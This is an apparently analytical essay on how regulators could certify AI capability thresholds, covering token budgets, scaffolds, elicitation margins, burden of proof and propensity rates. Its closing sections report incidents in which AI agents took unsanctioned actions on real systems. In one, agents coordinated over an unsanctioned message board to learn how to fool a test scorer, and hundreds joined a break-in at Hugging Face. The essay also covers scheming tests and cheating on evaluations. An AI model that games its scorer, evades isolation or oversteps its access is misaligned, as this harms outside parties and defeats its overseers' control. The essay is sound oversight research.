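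AISI also tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated attacks, a 32-step attack on a company's network and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. According to AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%. The gains showed no sign of a plateau and required no particular technical skill from the person running the agent.

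Newer models gain more from large token budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports time horizons for hacking tasks at an 80% success rate, a stricter standard than METR's 50%. For the best current models, the horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. Among models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A regulator that tested only with a small token budget would underestimate the newest models most, and would also underestimate how fast models were improving.

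A small token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI compared the fewest tokens used in a successful run on each task with the time a skilled person would need. A one-minute task took an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task took millions, and week-long work took billions. The relationship is a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1, so a 16-hour task needs roughly 7 to 16 times as many tokens as a one-hour task. If a rule set its threshold at 16 hours and allowed 2.5 million tokens per task, almost no model could reach the threshold, however capable it was.

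Larger token budgets help much more on some benchmarks than on others. McFadyen and colleagues ran up to 12 models on seven benchmarks with budgets far above the published norms. Going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. On SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark, going from about 16 million to 30 million added 0.3 points. Scores on HealthBench, which grades medical conversations, barely changed. METR raised Opus 4.5's budget in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and the model's time horizon hardly changed.

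AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), agents trying to improve other models used extra tokens mostly to refine their initial strategy, and more tokens didn't lead them to a different one when the task called for it. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) found that four agent systems all kept improving between 100,000 and 100 million tokens, but that past a certain point each tenfold increase added less than the one before.

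Kapoor and colleagues found that a higher reasoning setting did not improve accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons. The setting controls how long a model reasons, with a limit of about 4,000 tokens per reply for the Anthropic models, so the result is weak evidence about budgets of tens of millions of tokens.

A rule could try to avoid choosing a number by testing at the point where the curve flattens. METR (2026) pointed out the problem in July, which is that this score isn't well defined if the curve never flattens. McFadyen and colleagues offer a workable test. If y(B) is the score at the largest budget tried, B, the remaining growth is

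g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2,

measured in points per tenfold increase in tokens. They call growth weak when g is below 1, which means that the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points. By this standard, all ten models they examined on AISI's shorter hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens. A certifier who sees such a curve has only a lower bound, even for that one scaffold.

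### Four ways to write the rule

The simplest rule is to freeze the setup, giving every model the same test for years with one scaffold version, one set of tools and one budget. This costs little and makes results easy to compare, but the setup becomes outdated. When METR (2026) moved to new tasks and new testing software in January, it re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, and some would have needed major changes to the scaffold.

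A developer could also game a frozen setup without appearing to cheat, by training its model to work in the developer's own scaffold and neglecting the official one. Liu and Han cite research in which models fine-tuned on one scaffold's transcripts lost up to 29 points when moved to another. If the frozen setup is a public scaffold like the one in M's original test, M scores 5 hours and stays below the 16-hour line indefinitely, even if half the industry uses a better scaffold.

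A rule could instead require the best publicly known setup at the date of the test. This requirement stays up to date if approvals expire, but the certifier has to search for the best setup, which differs from model to model. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five human-designed scaffolds running the same model on a set of software issues. Together they solved 184 issues, while the best one alone solved 147. The difference probably overstates how much the best scaffold missed, since five runs of a single scaffold would also solve more issues together than one run. A certifier who tries only the most popular scaffold could still miss a good deal of what the model can do.

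Results are also harder to compare, because two models may be tested in different scaffolds. A developer can also keep its best scaffold private, so the test never includes it. M scores 5 hours today and passes, but if somebody publishes a scaffold as good as the specialists', M will fail its next test even though the company has changed nothing.

Another option, which McFadyen and colleagues recommend, is to report a full curve of score against budget. To limit the cost, a tester can run the tasks only at the largest budget, record when the agent succeeds, and work out the score at every smaller limit. An agent that knows its limit might behave differently, so the low end of the curve is approximate. At AISI's average of $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks would cost about $3,550. Most of the expense is probably in building enough long tasks.

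A curve of scores across inference budgets stays useful longer than a single score because a regulator can reread it as tokens get cheaper. Goemans and colleagues think that forecasting is more promising for gains from inference than for gains from scaffolds, and the curve provides the data for forecasting inference gains. It also prevents a developer from hiding a model's ability by testing it only with a small budget, though the developer can still choose a weak scaffold.

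A curve of time horizon against token budget can't settle whether a model crosses the threshold until the rule specifies the budget at which to read it. Suppose M's 5-hour test allowed 8 million tokens per task. AISI's figures of 2 hours and 14 hours imply that the time horizon grows roughly as the budget to the power 0.65. If M behaved like that, it would reach 16 hours at about six times its original budget, or 48 million tokens, with no work on the scaffold. A run of that size would cost between $10 and $60 at AISI's prices. If M instead behaved like Opus 4.5 in METR's test of Claude Code, it would still be near 5 hours at 32 million tokens. A single score at 8 million tokens can't distinguish these two cases, which call for very different regulation.

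Goemans and colleagues describe the last approach, which is to ask what an actor with stated resources could elicit from the model in a stated time. To make this testable, the rule would have to specify the number and skills of the people, how many weeks they have, their computing budget, whether they can retrain the model, and any special data or equipment. Evaluators would then do what that actor could do and report the best result.

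This standard follows the threat more closely than the others. The rule can specify the same resources for years, while repeated tests show what can be achieved with them at the time. It is also the most expensive standard and the hardest to reproduce, since two teams with the same allowance may get different results. Goemans and colleagues concede that even under this standard, a developer might not anticipate everything that outsiders could elicit.

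The easiest way to game it is to choose a weak actor or assign a half-hearted team. Regulators could prevent much of this by setting the profile themselves, hiring outside evaluators and requiring a log of every setup tried. The choice of actor also determines whether M passes. M reaches 5 hours and passes if the actor is a student with a free weekend and a downloaded scaffold, but reaches 20 hours and fails if the actor is a team with the specialists' skills, time and money. The student may be the right actor for an ordinary product, but not for a model that states would like to steal. Goemans and colleagues cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex scaffold around Claude Code in autumn 2025.

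| Rule | Comparability | Cost | Ageing | Ease of gaming | Result for M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen setup | High | Low | Poor | Easy, by tuning the model for a different scaffold | 5 hours, below the line indefinitely |
| Best publicly known setup | Medium | Medium | Good if approvals expire | Fairly easy, by keeping good scaffolds private | 5 hours, below the line until a better scaffold appears |
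| Curve of score against budget | High at equal budgets | Medium to high | Good for budgets, poor for scaffolds | Harder, though a weak scaffold still lowers the curve | Crosses 16 hours near 48 million tokens, or possibly never |
| Actor with stated resources | Low to medium | High | Good if evaluators repeat the test | Depends on who chooses the actor and the team | 5 hours for the student, 20 for the specialists |

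For a threshold that triggers serious duties, the actor-based rule is probably the best basis for the verdict, because it is the only one of the four meant to measure what people could do with the model. The others are still useful as steps in the procedure. A frozen setup is good for tracking trends and for screening, since most models are far from a 16-hour line and don't justify weeks of specialist work. The certifier could then run a budget curve for any model within some distance of the line, and bring in the specialist team if the curve is still rising. The right distance depends partly on gains that arrive after the test.

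## How much margin to leave for better elicitation

A certifier who has measured M at 5 hours has to allow for somebody else getting more out of it. The elicitation gap has three sources:

- Weak elicitation on the day. The testers used a poor scaffold or too few tokens, or the model refused tasks or held back. Better testing closes this part of the gap.
- Improvement after the test. People publish better scaffolds, and tokens get cheaper. No test prevents this, but an approval can expire before much of it builds up.
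- Actors with more skill or assets than the tester. A state may have better engineers than the certifier, or data the certifier will never see. The certifier can hire stronger testers, but beyond some point has to estimate.

M's gap comes mostly from skill. The specialists used only methods that already existed at the time of the test, so an early expiry date wouldn't have caught the problem. More trials in the public scaffold wouldn't have caught it either.

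### Inference, systems and asset gains

Goemans and colleagues instead sort gains by technique into inference, systems and asset gains. Inference and systems gains can appear on the day of the test, afterwards, or only for a stronger actor. Asset gains are by definition available only to a stronger actor.

Getting inference gain mostly takes money. Goemans and colleagues cite a technique that let Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, match larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. They also cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. A certifier can estimate this gain fairly well from a budget curve.

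The first person to achieve a systems gain needs skill, but anyone can copy a scaffold once its design is public. The gain may therefore be close to zero for months and then reach everyone at once. Goemans and colleagues think most products built on leading models add little to what the model could already do, while a small subset adds a lot. They also expect simple tools to add less as models improve, while complex scaffolds may add more. If that's right, a margin estimated from last year's models could be too small for this year's.

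Asset gain is the hardest to put a number on. Few actors hold classified data or specialised military hardware, and a certifier can't test with assets it isn't allowed to see. Goemans and colleagues suggest that developers work with national security authorities on such tests, though results from one unusual asset are of little use for predicting the gain from another. They also expect models that keep learning during use to be a problem for one-off tests, because the weights would change after approval.

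### What the measurements show

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson and colleagues, 2023) compares very different improvements on one scale, the compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which a developer would have to multiply training computation to get the same improvement. If a model with a search tool scores as well as a model trained with five times the computation and no tool, the tool's gain is 5. Goemans and colleagues cite this work for the finding that specialised data sets can be equivalent to multiplying training computation by 1,000.

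The scale is of limited use to a certifier because a multiple of training computation isn't a multiple of time horizon. It also doesn't show how fast gains accumulate on an unchanged model. Eli and Joel, two researchers working with the risk-assessment group SaferAI, extended the analysis to estimate that rate, but they got only very rough figures and concluded that the data were insufficient. They also thought it important to learn how well different enhancements combine, which matters for any formula that multiplies their effects.

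In March 2024, METR measured gains directly on 195 moderately easy agent tasks, with a budget of 500,000 tokens per task, to separate the effect of OpenAI's post-training from that of METR's own elicitation. Post-training is the further training that teaches a raw model to follow instructions and use tools. In a simple scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 solved 5% of the tasks and the June 2023 release solved 30%. Using unrounded scores, METR put the gain at 26 points, about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

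METR then improved the prompts and tools. It also had the agent generate eight possible actions at each step and take the one that a trained reward model rated highest. The success rate rose another 8 points to 38%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

Outside elicitation therefore seems to improve a raw model a lot, and to improve a model much less if its developer has already trained it well as an agent. METR called its results inconclusive and expected substantial headroom to remain. It could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's interface, it left out some obvious techniques, and its tasks weren't chosen to resemble dangerous work, where developers may have done less to bring out a model's ability. On the other hand, METR spent only a day or two on the raw model, so the 26 points may overstate what post-training added.

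The newest measurements come from scaffolds that AI systems improve automatically. *Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) took a scaffold that had evolved on the paper's experiments and applied it unchanged to PostTrainBench, where agents try to improve other models. The average score rose from 35.7 to 42.3 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 30.3 to 37.2 with GLM-5.2, a gain of about a fifth for each. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini built a scaffold for itself that raised its score by 0.17 to 0.22 over no scaffold. The best scaffolds in that study got part of their advantage by turning regularities in the benchmark into code, which wouldn't help much with real work.

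Even a small compute budget can improve an agent's performance. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* reports that eight hours of computation on a single high-end chip raised an agent's score on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40% relative to its starting point.

Some of these gains are smaller than they seem. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) finds that a large share of the gains from automatically evolved scaffolds often comes from overfitting to the test tasks or from extra computation. On a creativity benchmark that rewards a larger pool of answers, extra computation explained 75% of one method's gain. The improvement on SWE-bench was clearer and carried over to new tasks.

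A certifier should leave overfitting to a benchmark out of the margin, because it doesn't help an attacker. The margin should include extra computation, because an attacker can buy it too, but the certifier has to avoid counting it twice, once as a better scaffold and again as a larger budget.

### Models that did better after their first assessment

GPT-4 Turbo is the most extreme example. It originally scored 5% at exploiting buffer overflows. A certifier relying on that score would have needed a twentyfold margin on the success rate to cover what the model achieved in Project Naptime's scaffold with several attempts. Most of that gap probably came from weak elicitation in the original test, since nobody retrained the model.

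Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench Hard nearly doubled when Carlini moved the model to Claude Code. The first score came from a scaffold built for that benchmark, so nobody had an obvious reason to think it was too low.

A weaker model can also catch up with a stronger one that has already attracted restrictions. In *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, Schneier (2026) cites an analysis of a smaller, cheaper model that he considers just as good as Anthropic's Claude Mythos at finding vulnerabilities if the user provides more scaffolding. He gives no figures, so this is weaker evidence than the other two examples.

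To compare these gains with a margin on M's time horizon, a certifier has to convert success rates into hours. The METR curve allows a rough conversion. If a model with horizon h succeeds with probability p on tasks of length t, then

p / (1 − p) = (h/t)^b.

On the same tasks, the ratio of the two odds of success therefore equals the ratio of the two horizons raised to the power b. The table assumes that b = 1 and that all tasks within a benchmark are the same length, so the values in the last column are only approximate.

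| Change | Before | After | Implied horizon multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tuning of GPT-4 | 30% | 38% | 1.4 |
| Opus 4.5 in a different scaffold | 42% | 78% | 5 |
| OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4 | 5% | 30% | 8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo in Naptime, one attempt | 5% | 71% | 47 |

AISI increased one recent model's hacking horizon sixfold, from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, just by raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million. The specialists' fourfold gain on M is not an extreme case. Aikido, a security company, cites researchers at UCSB who ran Claude Opus 4.6 in several scaffolds and found that the best one passed four times as many tests as the worst. A certifier would see a gap that large only if it had picked the worst scaffold, and four times as many tests passed does not necessarily mean a time horizon four times as long.

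These examples show that test scores can rise by more than a plausible margin without any change to the weights. None of them shows a model crossing a company's formal threshold after the company had cleared the model.

### Does the base model still set the limit?

Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the base model limits what any scaffold or budget can achieve. If so, certifiers need only a small margin, and regulators can concentrate on the few companies that train the strongest models. Most of the striking demonstrations, Big Sleep included, used leading or nearly leading models.

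A fair amount of evidence suggests that further elicitation may add little to a model that is already well trained. METR's elicitation gained only 8 points on a model that OpenAI had already post-trained well, and competent coding scaffolds mostly perform about the same. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 found serious software flaws without custom scaffolding or specialised prompts, notably better than earlier models did.

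The PostTrainBench results support both sides. GLM-5.2 scored 37.2 in the evolved scaffold, slightly more than Opus 4.8 scored in the default one. But Opus 4.8 led by 5.4 points when both models used the default scaffold and by 5.1 when both used the evolved one, so the better scaffold raised both by about the same amount.

Goemans and colleagues reply that as widely available AI improves, more people can achieve dangerous results, even if the leading models stay ahead. I'd add that a threshold depends on how capable a model is, not how it ranks against others. The base model may well determine which of two systems is better, but applying a 16-hour threshold requires knowing whether each one can reach 16 hours.

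The objection does mean that a certifier shouldn't add a fixed number of hours to every result, because scaffolding is unlikely to turn a very weak model into a strong one. A multiplier avoids this problem, since an eightfold margin raises a two-minute horizon to only 16 minutes.

### A formula for the margin

Each source of the gap can have its own multiplier. Let h be the measured time horizon, e an allowance for test error (including weak elicitation on the day), a the advantage of the strongest relevant actor over the tester, g the growth from better techniques while the certificate is valid, and L the line. M passes if

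h × e × a × g < L.

Suppose, for illustration, that e is 1.3, that a is 1.5, and that better techniques double the horizon of an unchanged model every year, so that g = 2^(t/12) for a certificate that lasts t months. With M's 5 hours, a six-month certificate gives 5 × 1.3 × 1.5 × 1.41 = 13.8 hours, and M passes. A twelve-month certificate gives 5 × 1.3 × 1.5 × 2 = 19.5 hours, and M fails. The longest certificate M could get is about eight and a half months.

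| Life of the certificate | Total margin | M's projected horizon | Highest measured horizon that passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.3 | 11.6 hours | 6.9 hours |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 13.8 hours | 5.8 hours |
| 12 months | 3.9 | 19.5 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 24 months | 7.8 | 39.0 hours | 2.0 hours |

The six-month verdict is wrong, because specialists can already get 20 hours out of M. That is a fourfold gain, and the whole margin is only a factor of 2.8. The mistake is in the allowances for error and skill, whose product is 1.95. If the certifier had set that product at 4, M's projected horizon at six months would have been 28 hours. Shortening the certificate would make things worse, because it would reduce the total margin without raising the allowance for skill.

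How do the illustrative inputs compare with the evidence?

An allowance of 1.3 for test error looks too small, since the upper end of METR's interval for Opus 4.5 was about 4.2 times its central estimate. Modelling choices add more uncertainty. When METR (2026) corrected a curve-fitting mistake, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%. How METR detects and treats cheating can matter far more than either. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, the horizon was 11.3 hours if attempts to cheat counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. Those results fall on opposite sides of a 16-hour line, and no sensible multiplier covers a factor of 24, so the rule has to specify how to score cheating.

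The allowance of 1.5 for a stronger actor is close to the 1.4 implied by METR's work on GPT-4. It is reasonable if the certifier has already used a competent scaffold, a large token budget and some fine-tuning. If the certifier has done none of this, the five- or sixfold gains in the other examples are a better guide.

Growth is the least certain input, since nobody seems to have measured it well for a fixed model. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the hacking horizon of leading models was doubling every 4.7 months, and two later models did significantly better than that trend. With a 4.7-month doubling time, g would be 2.4 over six months and M's projected horizon would be 23.6 hours. But the AISI trend includes new base models, so it probably overstates what better techniques add to an old one. A certifier could get a more relevant figure by retesting older models every year with the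 newest scaffolds.

Multiplying the factors also assumes that they are independent. They may overlap, as when a strong actor already uses the scaffold that everyone will have next year. They may also reinforce each other, as Goemans and colleagues suggest complex scaffolds and strong models do.

### How cautious each factor should be

A certifier who chooses a worst-case value for every factor will end up with a much wider margin than intended. Suppose that e, a and g each have a 5% chance of being more than twice the best guess. Doubling all three makes the margin eight times as large, but all three guesses are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction at once. If the errors are independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the product has a 5% chance of exceeding 2^√3 (about 3.3) times its best guess. The certifier should set one overall confidence level and calculate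 the margin from that.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, offer a way to think about the shortfall on the day. In their model, the estimate of how dangerous a system is equals the most severe danger that any test detected, and the system always fails tests above its true level. If the tests are equally sensitive at all levels, with sensitivity r, the chance that the true level exceeds the estimate by more than d is

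e^(−rd),

where e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not the test-error factor. The average shortfall is 1/r, and a margin of about three times the average shortfall is enough 95% of the time.

Suppose a certifier measures danger in doublings of the time horizon. If good testers underestimate the horizon by half a doubling on average, the margin should be 1.5 doublings, a factor of 2.8. That would use up M's whole six-month margin and leave nothing for growth. If testers underestimate it by a full doubling on average, the margin should be three doublings, a factor of eight. The specialists' result is two doublings above M's first test, and a miss that large would happen about 2% of the time with the better testers and 14% with the worse ones.

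This depends heavily on the average shortfall, which a certifier would have to learn from past surprises. Bova and colleagues add that competition between developers can limit investment in testing, so that estimates fall further below true capability and it takes longer to notice that a system has crossed a threshold.

### The margins companies have used

Companies have rarely published their margin as a multiplier. Most of their margins take the form of retest intervals, lower alert lines or a general promise to be cautious.

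The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* that took effect in May 2025 required a full assessment once a model was notably more capable than the last one fully assessed. A model met this condition after either a fourfold increase in effective compute (which counts better algorithms as well as more computation) or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation methods. Anthropic used calendar time for elicitation because it had no metric for the effect of these methods.

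The assessment had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Anthropic said it left this margin in case someone stole the model or modified it in the months after testing, but acknowledged that such effects were very difficult to estimate. "Widely accessible" meant available to a moderately resourced group without confidential information or a lot of custom infrastructure. The margin therefore covered improvements in public techniques, but not gains from such resources or what the best-funded states could do.

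The same policy also left a margin by using an easier test. Anthropic considered its two thresholds for automated AI research safely out of reach if a model couldn't do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. An easier test is useful because testers can measure failure on it more reliably than failure on a threshold that no model is near.

Other companies that set intervals chose similar ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve frameworks. Naver, a South Korean internet company, planned to evaluate every three months or whenever performance increased sixfold. Microsoft committed to retesting at least every six months to catch progress in fine-tuning and tools. Seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on evaluation frequency, and seven scored 10% or less on accounting for gains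 after training.

Reassessing at fixed calendar intervals can catch capability gains that a compute trigger misses. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that companies mostly reassess after training events, such as a finished post-training run or a jump in effective compute. An agent that rewrites its own scaffold between assessments can become more capable without triggering a new test. The paper recommends monitoring whether the scaffold is expanding itself.

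Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* builds in a margin by setting an alert threshold below each critical capability level, the point at which a model could pose severe risks without extra protection. The alert is supposed to go off when a model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. If faster progress makes this "safety buffer" inadequate, the company may lower the alert threshold or test more often. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cybersecurity but not the critical level.

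This approach would divide the 16-hour line in M's rule by the total margin. With the illustrative six-month margin, the alert would be at 5.8 hours, so M would stay just under it and nobody would look further. A certifier worried about a fourfold gain on the day would have to set the alert at 2.8 hours, after including six months of growth.

Outside evaluators have used margins too. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged that further development would pose low risk if trends held, based on what it called an aggressive extrapolation of the time horizon over the next six months, but it couldn't rule out a break in the trend, for example from an algorithmic breakthrough. Because that extrapolation covers models OpenAI might build next, it should leave a wider margin than a single unchanged model would need.

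### "Cannot rule out" as a burden of proof

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use. OpenAI says it applies appropriate safety margins but doesn't give their size. It also says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence, because it couldn't rule out that the model had.

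OpenAI did this in August 2026 with Astra, which was then unreleased. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that, after internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the higher of its two cybersecurity thresholds. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the lower level, High.

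OpenAI tightened its security controls and paused internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet them. It also monitored all uses of Astra as an agent, including during training, and planned to have government agencies and selected safety organisations test the model. It took these steps before it had established that Astra was at the Critical level.

The margin amounts to a rule about who bears the burden of proof when the evidence is inconclusive. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under 2 hours to over 20. If a regulator has to show that a model is above a 16-hour line, Opus 4.5 passes, because the lower end of its interval is far below 16. If the developer has to show that the model is below the line, Opus 4.5 fails, because the upper end is above 16.

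I think the burden of proof should usually fall on the developer, mostly because of incentives. If the regulator has to prove danger, a developer benefits from weak tests, since a low score clears the model. Requiring the developer to prove safety removes that benefit, because weak tests leave more uncertainty and make approval harder to get. The developer also has better access to the model and knows more about its training.

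The rule has two weaknesses as companies now apply it. First, the developer decides whether it can rule a threshold out, so a company that wants to launch can judge its own evidence sufficient. Second, "cannot rule out" has no probability attached, so it could describe a model that is probably over the threshold or one with a 3% chance of being over it. Taken literally, it would apply to nearly every model, because no test can exclude every possible setup. A regulator could fix this by stating the standard as a number, for example by requiring the developer to show a probability below 5% that any listed actor gets the model over the threshold while the certificate lasts.

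### When the margin is too wide

With the illustrative inputs, Opus 4.5's 4 hours 49 minutes becomes about 13.3 hours after six months, so the model passes. If the certifier raises the allowance for test error to 4.2, to match the upper end of METR's interval, the total margin becomes a factor of about nine. A model would then have to measure below 1.8 hours to pass, so Opus 4.5 would fail.

If the margin is so wide that every useful agent fails, the threshold no longer distinguishes dangerous models from harmless ones. Developers have less reason to test carefully, since a better test can't change the verdict, and customers lose products that would have been safe. Regulators would also be pressed to grant exemptions, probably with weaker justification than a narrower margin would have needed.

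There is a reasonable case for wide margins anyway. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues that if a provider can't bound what others will elicit, restricting access to the model is a "rational hedge". Wrongly clearing a model that can do great damage could be much worse than wrongly holding back a safe one, especially if the developer can't withdraw it afterwards. The paper also recommends that providers publish each result as a lower bound, with the test conditions, so that people downstream know what wasn't tested.

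The right margin depends largely on what the threshold triggers. An eightfold margin seems fine for security and reporting duties, but with a ban it would remove many harmless systems from the market. A model whose measured result is below the threshold but whose upper estimate is above it should get a more thorough test before any decision to ban it.

The certifier can then set the margin according to the quality of that test. A developer that submits one run in a public scaffold might need a margin of a factor of eight, while one that pays for an outside team, a large token budget and fine-tuning to remove refusals might need only a factor of two. This gives developers a reason to find their models' abilities before somebody else does. A few engineer-weeks of tuning costs little compared with training a model. A similar effort by specialists would have produced M's 20-hour result before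 the certificate was issued, showing that M was over the threshold without any margin.

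## Propensity: instructed and spontaneous autonomous action

An elicitation margin accounts for what people could get M to do, but not for what M does when nobody is trying to elicit anything unusual. M takes an unauthorised step in 1 of every 2,000 agent runs, and a certifier couldn't learn from working on M's scaffold whether the next customer will see the same rate.

Propensity, the rate at which a model does something unasked, depends on the circumstances. If c is a set of circumstances, then

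r(c) = the share of runs in c in which the model takes the action.

A model therefore has many propensities, one for each set of circumstances. Its rate in actual use is an average of them, weighted by how often each set comes up. If a fraction w(c) of runs take place in circumstances c, then

overall rate = the sum of w(c) × r(c) over all c.

For example, suppose M never takes an unauthorised step when its task is going well, but takes one in 5% of the runs where something blocks the task, such as a failed login. If 1% of runs hit a block, the overall rate is 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 2,000. A customer whose tasks hit a block 20% of the time would see a rate of 1 in 100 from the same weights.

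The choice of denominator matters just as much. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models got into real outside systems during hacking tests. Evaluators had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them with access. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents, or 1 in 47,000. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found only the same four, or 1 in 120 million.

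By contrast, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (about 21%) of a hacking test at AISI. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. Most of the 481 million transcripts probably offered no chance of reaching an outside system, since a first scan for signs of internet access flagged only 9.2 million of them. The 9-in-43 rate is the relevant figure for someone who plans to give Mythos 5 a hacking task and an internet connection, though with so few runs its 95% interval is about 11% to 35%.

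### How many runs a certifier needs

At a rate of 1 in 2,000, a customer who runs M 10,000 times should expect 5 unauthorised steps. The chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^10,000 ≈ 99%.

To show with 95% confidence that a model takes an unauthorised step in fewer than 1 in 2,000 runs, a tester needs about 6,000 runs without a single such step. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 clean runs. A model that takes an unauthorised step in 1 of every 2,000 runs would take about 15 in that many runs, and so would fail the test.

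A test that allows no events will often fail good models. If the limit is 1 in 2,000 runs, a model whose true rate is 1 in 10,000 is five times better than required, but it has only a 55% chance of completing 6,000 runs without an event. Allowing one event in a longer test would pass such a model more often, with the same 5% risk of passing a model whose rate is exactly at the limit.

| Model's true rate | Passes with no events in 6,000 runs | Passes with at most one event in 9,500 runs |
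|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 55% | 75% |
| 1 in 20,000 | 74% | 92% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 94% | Over 99% |

AISI paid about $10 for an average run in its hacking tests. At that price, 9,500 runs cost about $95,000, which a large developer can easily afford. But those runs cover only one set of circumstances, and the limit on the rate of catastrophic actions would have to be far lower. Showing that an action occurs in fewer than 1 in a million runs takes about 3 million runs in which it never occurs, or $30 million at the same price.

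### Four steps from instructed to unprompted

People often divide a model's actions into those it takes on instruction and those it takes spontaneously. "Spontaneous" then covers some very different cases, so it's more useful to distinguish four steps:

- Instructed: someone tells the model to take the action. A tester tells M to log in to a second system with a password from a file, and M does so.
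- Rewarded: nobody asks for the action, but it serves the goal that someone has set. An operator tells M to get the highest score it can on a test, whatever it takes, and the password opens the folder with the answers.
- Incidental: the model takes the action in the course of an ordinary task that doesn't call for it. A user asks M to summarise some files, one of them won't open, and M uses the password to fetch a copy from another system.
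- Unprompted: nothing in the instructions or the task leads to the action. M finishes the summary and then, with budget left over, logs in to the other system anyway.

An instructed action is evidence about capability and obedience, not propensity. The operator is partly responsible for rewarded actions, and a more careful prompt may prevent them. Incidental actions are more worrying for an ordinary customer, because a model can meet an obstacle in almost any task. Unprompted actions would be the best evidence that a model has aims of its own.

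Tests for scheming from around 2024, such as Apollo Research's, mostly produced actions that the test setup rewarded. The testers gave a model a goal, often in emphatic terms, and put it in a situation where deceiving its overseers would help it reach that goal. Several leading models of the time did deceive them. The tests showed that models could behave this way but gave little idea of how often they would in normal use, and companies have long since replaced those models.

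Much of the harmful behavior in recent incidents seems to be rewarded or incidental. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents in the company's own tests and AISI's partly to a failure of operational security and partly to two problems with the models. One is a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. The other is motivated reasoning, in which a model persuades itself that what it was about to do is acceptable.

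### The Hugging Face incident

The best-documented case of unrequested autonomous action occurred at OpenAI in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account. Two of the investigators work at METR, and the third came from Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

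OpenAI was running a capability test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a practice program through one specified flaw. It had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* reported that OpenAI had also deliberately reduced the models' safeguards. The instructions told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail.

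The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its targets can't be broken in the specified way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave messages for one another on an internal OpenAI system. About 1,200 agents used this unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into Hugging Face.

Nobody at OpenAI directed the break-in. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents' main aim was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. They believed the scorer would check their transcripts for signs of cheating. It did not, so they could have got full marks with answers they had already worked out. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They still joined because they expected the group's research into cheating to be useful, and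 because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

Heavy use of computation seems to have contributed. OpenAI said that the models had become "hyperfocused" and had used substantial inference compute on the problem, and many agents ran for several days. The agent that started the main message board posted its first message about seven hours after finding that it could write there. A test that stopped each agent after an hour would probably have recorded no message board and no attack. Reports of propensity, like reports of capability, therefore need to state the inference budget.

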